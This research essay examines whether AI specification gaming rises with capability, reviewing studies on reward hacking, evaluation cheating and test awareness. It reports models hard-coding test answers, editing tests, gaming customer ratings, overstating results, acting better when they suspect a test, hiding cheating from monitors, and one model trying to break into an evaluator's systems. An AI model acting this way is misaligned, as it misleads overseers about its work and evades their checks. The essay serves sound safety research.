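Isolating a factor's effect on gaming, even perfectly, would not show why gaming increases with capability. A factor contributes to that trend only if it changes as models become more capable, or if stronger models respond to it differently. In the Wordle experiment, disclosing the file's location raised use of the file from 0% to 100% in both Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5. The two models behaved identically at every level of disclosure, so disclosure explains no difference between them.

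Difficulty could even counteract the trend, since a stronger model finds the same task easier. To attribute a trend to discovery or cost, researchers would have to compare how often weaker and stronger models find the same exploits, and the route costs of exploits and honest work for each model.

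## What explains differences in gaming between weaker and stronger models

Route discovery and route cost can explain differences in gaming between weaker and stronger models only if stronger models game more. Experiments on small simulated agents in 2022 found that more capable agents did, but later comparisons of language models have given mixed results. One explanation is that a model's training affects gaming more than its capability does.

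### Four ways to make an agent more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks and made the agents more capable by enlarging the neural network, training it for longer, letting it choose its actions more finely, and giving it better information.

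They define an agent's optimization power as its "effective search space of policies", so their prediction resembles the availability claim. But only finer actions directly enlarge the set of actions available to an agent. In the traffic simulation, the researchers rounded each car's acceleration to a multiple of a fixed step. Halving the step keeps every old option and adds new ones in between. A larger network lets the agent follow more complicated rules for choosing among the same actions, and better information lets those rules depend on more. Longer training gives the agent more time to find a good rule.

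As networks grew, proxy scores rose, but true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular network size. One traffic proxy, for example, replaced average commuting time with average speed. Small networks let cars merge from the slip road, which slowed the motorway slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars. Most cars were already on the motorway, so average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer.

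Any optimizer that takes the best route it has found can switch routes suddenly. If stopping scores slightly less than merging for one network and slightly more for the next, behaviour changes completely, but the proxy score should barely move because the two routes score almost the same. Pan and colleagues report that the proxy score rose rapidly at these thresholds. This suggests that the larger networks discovered a new route, which can raise the score abruptly. The evidence is weak, since the study compared a limited number of networks for each proxy and did not check which routes the smaller ones had tried.

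Their other results fit the availability claim less well. When agents could take finer actions, true reward fell while the proxy score stayed roughly constant, and better information had a similar but smaller effect. An agent that had found a better way to game the proxy should have scored higher on it. Much of the harm also came from neglecting what the proxy left out, as in the multitask model. In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out political cost, and larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than the public would have liked.

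In Riverraid, greater capability simply helped. The proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and so earned more of the true reward, which was the game score. (A few agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on.)

Pan and colleagues expected gaming to become more pronounced as systems grew larger, unless someone took countermeasures. They trained their own agents only on the proxy, so nothing in that training could have discouraged gaming. Companies train language models to follow instructions and behave well, which may count as a countermeasure.

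### Comparisons between language models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether language models can carry out cyberattacks. The model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules limit how it may search. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI used an automated monitor to flag attempts that broke the rules. Some models had searched the internet for solutions, and others had attacked systems that weren't the target.

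*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that all five models cheated in some attempts, at rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With about 475 attempts per model, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI saw no clear trend in cheating with capability.

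METR, another group that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. The same model did not stand out in AISI's tests, so a model's rank depends a good deal on the tasks.

The security company Gray Swan found much larger differences in December 2026. Its test, described in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, gamed the task in 0.8% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude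 Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. If gaming simply rose with capability, GPT-6.2 Astra should not have had the lowest rate of all. But the grouping by company doesn't show what those companies did differently. They may have made their models less willing to game, or trained them on scenarios much like Gray Swan's.

### Falling rates on fixed benchmarks

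*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave models 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained the tests. A model could game a problem by writing the expected answers into its code or by editing the tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, gaming fell as capability rose. Across all developers, gaming showed no significant trend over time.

Gabor and colleagues warn that gaming may have moved to harder tasks instead of declining. Suppose a model never games problems it can solve and games half of those it can't. If it solves 40% of a benchmark, it games 30%. A successor that solves 90% games only 5%, even though it still games half the problems it can't solve. On a new benchmark where the successor solves only 40%, it would game 30%. The cost claim predicts this pattern, because a stronger model finds honest work easier on the old problems.

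Gabor and colleagues' results for three commercial coding agents suggest that failure to find a legitimate solution does not fully explain why some models game more than others. Most problems had fair tests, and on these Claude Sonnet 4 found a legitimate solution 42.1% of the time, GPT-5 77.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.6%. In 39% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4 did not find one, it submitted hard-coded answers or a rough rule that happened to suit the tests. The figure was 6% for GPT-5 and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gabor and colleagues class the rough rules as undesirable but not as blatant gaming. Gemini could hard-code answers, since it did so on two of nine problems whose tests rejected valid solutions. However, the agents ran in different software with different instructions, which may account for some of the difference.

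Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, also found less gaming in stronger models. Their 30 tasks range from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, and the hidden ones might check a query that does both. They measure gaming as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

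Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results because they passed more of the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as gaming because the instructions already require the features to work together. But an agent that honestly tries to build a database and connects the parts badly will also show a gap. One agent clearly gamed its task by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the tests. Many smaller gaps may just be poor work, in which case stronger models do better because they are better programmers.

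For the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew sharply with task length, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines but reached 100 on tasks over 25,000. Giving stronger models longer tasks could therefore cancel the improvement from greater capability.

### More search by the same model

Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of search because they vary in too many other ways, so it helps to give one model more search. Zhao and colleagues let agents revise their programs over many steps. The gap persisted with further steps and widened in several settings, especially among the worst runs. The availability claim predicts this for search within a single model, though the same caveat about what the gap measures applies.

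Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, varied how long models reasoned before acting in eight settings with exploits that need little skill. In one setting, a customer-service agent must send every customer a link for rating its work, but it can game its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. All six models they tested this way gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them.

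Longer reasoning can increase or reduce gaming, because it gives a model more time both to find an exploit and to decide against using it. In a setting where agents could reach a sales target by recording invalid sales, extra reasoning led two Claude models to game less and OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to game more. With no reasoning, the Claude models gamed at least as much as they did at either level of reasoning.

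Training had a larger and more consistent effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was produced by training the first with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. Gaming was 32% to 170% more frequent after this training. A comparison of two related DeepSeek models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also suggests that such training increases gaming.

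These pairs provide the best evidence in language models that gaming rises with capability. They largely control for differences in models' ability to discover exploits, because the exploits were easy and some prompts described them. In one setting, for instance, the prompt stated which wrong answer would score highest. But some of the earlier models made too little progress in a data-entry task to game it, so part of the rise came from being able to execute the exploit. Gaming also roughly quadrupled in programming tasks, compared with a 43% rise in the others. Many of the training problems involved programming, so the models may have learned exploits during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise came from such learning and how much from a general change in how the models reason.

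### The view that willingness matters most

AISI draws a different conclusion from its flat results. It thinks cheating is "substantially shaped" by how developers train a model, including training to align it with people's intentions, and not by capability alone. On this view, discovery and route cost still matter, but differences in willingness are large enough to hide their effects. The comparison of training pairs also fits this view if reinforcement learning makes models more willing to game proxies and later alignment training makes them less willing. Gaming in finished models would then depend on the mix of training they received and have no simple relation to capability.

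However, AISI did not measure willingness. It inferred that willingness was important from the absence of a trend, which several other factors could also explain. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured something closer to willingness in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they aimed to test how far a model's behaviour follows what the grader rewards when someone else with authority wants the opposite.

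They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward programs that use list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python), while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then asked both copies to write programs and calculated

grader gap = (share using comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (share using comprehensions when the grader rewards loops).

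If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap. Using two copies helps rule out the simpler explanation that a model uses comprehensions more just because it has read so much about them.

Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap in successive versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the corresponding gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

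Discovery and effort cannot explain this result, because the model already knew both ways of writing a loop and neither takes noticeably more work. In a second experiment with higher stakes, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. This belief made little difference to the early version's honesty.

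Reward-seeking isn't the same as gaming. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may game out of habit, for example by marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering rewards. A reward-seeker may also behave well if it believes that good behaviour scores highest. Still, the two seem to be connected. Højmark and colleagues measured a grader gap of 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to game its rewards, against 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, which had not learned to game as strongly.

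The o3 run can't show that willingness matters more than discovery, since both may have increased together. OpenAI reports that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their environment graded or monitored them as this kind of training went on. A model that thinks about its grader more often is presumably more likely to notice the grader's flaws. Discovery may also create willingness. If a capable model finds exploits in its training problems and is rewarded for them, it learns that exploits are worth using. A later test would then record greater willingness, even though better search originally caused it.

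### Models that understand the evaluator but game less

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured how well models understood a flawed evaluator as they learned to exploit it. They trained models on programming problems using an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. At intervals, they showed each model a fixed set of programs that passed these tests without solving the problem, and asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. The understanding score is the share of programs for which the model answered all three questions well.

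In the main model, which had 14 billion parameters, the ability to explain exploits became common around step 103 of training, before sustained gaming began around step 164. Versions of the model that rarely gamed but scored high on understanding exploits gamed much more 20 steps later. Understanding and gaming also depended on model size, as the table shows.

| Model | Understanding score | Gaming rate |
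|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.48 |

In the three Qwen models, the gaming rate is about 0.8 times the understanding score at every size. Larger models may therefore have gamed more because they understood more, with no change in how readily they used what they knew. This is some of the best evidence for the availability claim in language models. But the ratio isn't a true use rate, because the score measures whether a model can explain an exploit it has been shown, which is easier than finding one.

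Llama 3 8B Instruct is an exception to the pattern. It understood the evaluator best of the models compared but gamed less than the other instruction-tuned models, with a ratio below 0.6. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed gaming. This supports the willingness view, but they did not test the explanation, and it rests on a single model.

In a further experiment, changing the reward sharply reduced a model's gaming but barely affected its understanding. Beigi and colleagues took a model that gamed about 40% of problems and switched its reward to a complete set of tests, which the exploits could not pass. Gaming fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the understanding score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained gaming returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The 3% rate alone would have given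 no reason to expect so quick a relapse.

### One line about being tested

In a small experiment from November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. With one sentence added to the start of the prompt, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour," the rate dropped to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

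The shortcut and the effort it took were the same with and without the line. The line doesn't describe the shortcut, and if it had prompted the model to look for one, the rate should have risen. The remaining explanations are that the model expected a higher penalty or was less willing to take the shortcut. The line contains no threat, but a model that has lost reward for misbehaving in similar tests may have learned to expect a penalty when someone is watching. Or the model may have inferred from the line what the task was for, and so considered the shortcut inappropriate. Either change would make the model less likely to take the shortcut, so the drop to 7% doesn't show which one occurred.

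A third possibility is that the line changed the proxy. If the benchmark measures behaviour, good behaviour scores well, so a reward-seeker would avoid the shortcut to get a high score, which is also why it would otherwise take it. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern about honesty tests in general. If so, the 7% is weak evidence of how the model acts when it believes that only the result counts.

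Further prompts could help separate these explanations. If the prompt adds that nobody will review this run, the line should lose most of its effect if the model feared a penalty, but the effect should persist if the line made the shortcut seem inappropriate. A prompt saying that the benchmark measures only the speed of the finished program would test whether the model was following the score. Each prompt would work only if the model believed it, which is doubtful for a model that suspects it is being tested.

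Prompts with explicit penalties don't settle the question either. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The harshest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the prompt changed both the penalty and the clarity of the rules. The models that still cheated searched the web less and probed the test's own infrastructure more, so some of them seem to have looked for other routes.

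The Fable test also makes trends harder to interpret. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, gaming fell by 23 percentage points without the added line and by 46 points with it. An evaluator whose tests are easy to recognize would see far more improvement than one whose tests look like ordinary work. peralice found something similar in a wider set of planted shortcuts, where Fable 5.2 gamed about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Outside such obvious traps, the two models seemed to exploit weak graders and overstate their results about equally often. peralice calls these findings tentative, and the added line was tried in only one environment.

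Test awareness appears to be growing in related models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

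### What each study controlled

In *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, Ulurmak and Kurban argue that identifying which Goodhart mechanism produced a symptom such as gaming requires separate evidence of the mechanism. This applies to all these comparisons. The table shows how far each study provides such evidence for discovery, cost and willingness. "Left free" means the factor could differ between the models or conditions and nobody measured it.

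| Study | Discovery | Cost | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Left free | Left free | Held fixed, since agents learned only from the proxy |
| AISI | Left free | Left free | Left free |
| Gray Swan's tests | Left free | Left free | Left free |
| Gabor and colleagues | Left free | Left free | Left free |
| Zhao and colleagues | Left free, with search steps varied | Left free, with task length varied | Left free |
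| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Partly held fixed by easy or disclosed exploits | Exploit effort kept low, honest work left free | Left free |
| Kouremetis | Left free | Expected penalty varied | Varied by the same prompts |
| Højmark and colleagues | Held fixed | Effort held fixed | Measured, as response to the grader |
| Beigi and colleagues | Partly measured, as understanding of exploits | Left free | Left free |
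| peralice | Probably held fixed | Effort held fixed, expected penalty left free | Left free |

The studies that compare the most models have the weakest controls. Better-controlled studies mostly follow a single model or a few related ones, so they can show that a factor affects gaming but not that it explains the differences between models in general use.

### Why a flat rate doesn't refute the availability claim

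A rise in discovery can be offset by a fall in use, as in these three invented models.

| Model | Finds an exploit | Uses it once found | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Stronger | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Strongest | 80% | 10% | 8% |

Gaming never rises as models get stronger, yet the strongest model finds exploits four times as often as the weakest. If it went back to using 60% of the exploits it finds, it would game 48% of tasks. Use can rebound quickly when an exploit is rewarded again, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' experiment. A developer who relies on a model's low willingness to use exploits therefore needs it to hold in every situation where the model works, including those that don't look like tests.

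Stronger models may also hide their gaming better. Suppose a weaker model cheats in 10% of attempts and the monitor catches 90% of them, while a stronger model cheats in 18% and the monitor catches half. Both have a measured rate of 9%. AISI describes its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. The models it tested often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit to it when asked.

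The average cheating rate can stay flat while the worst cases become more serious. In AISI's tests, one task was accidentally impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI's secure design prevented any damage. The cheating rate counts that attempt the same as a web search for the answer.

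The flat and falling rates do count against a simple prediction that gaming must rise with capability, whatever else developers do. This defence of the availability claim preserves only the narrower claim that stronger search pushes gaming up, even when other factors outweigh that effect. If any observed rate is compatible with the narrower claim, no observed rate supports it, and it needs evidence about route discovery itself.

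One way to get such evidence is to tell weaker and stronger models to look for exploits, which removes most differences in willingness. If the stronger models found no more than the weaker ones, that would count against the availability claim. While preparing its experiments on gaming, EleutherAI noticed that Llama models prompted to look for exploits were significantly less able to find them than Qwen 3 models, which it had chosen partly because they were fairly strong programmers. This observation was incidental and covered only two families of models, but it concerns discovery directly, unlike a gaming rate.
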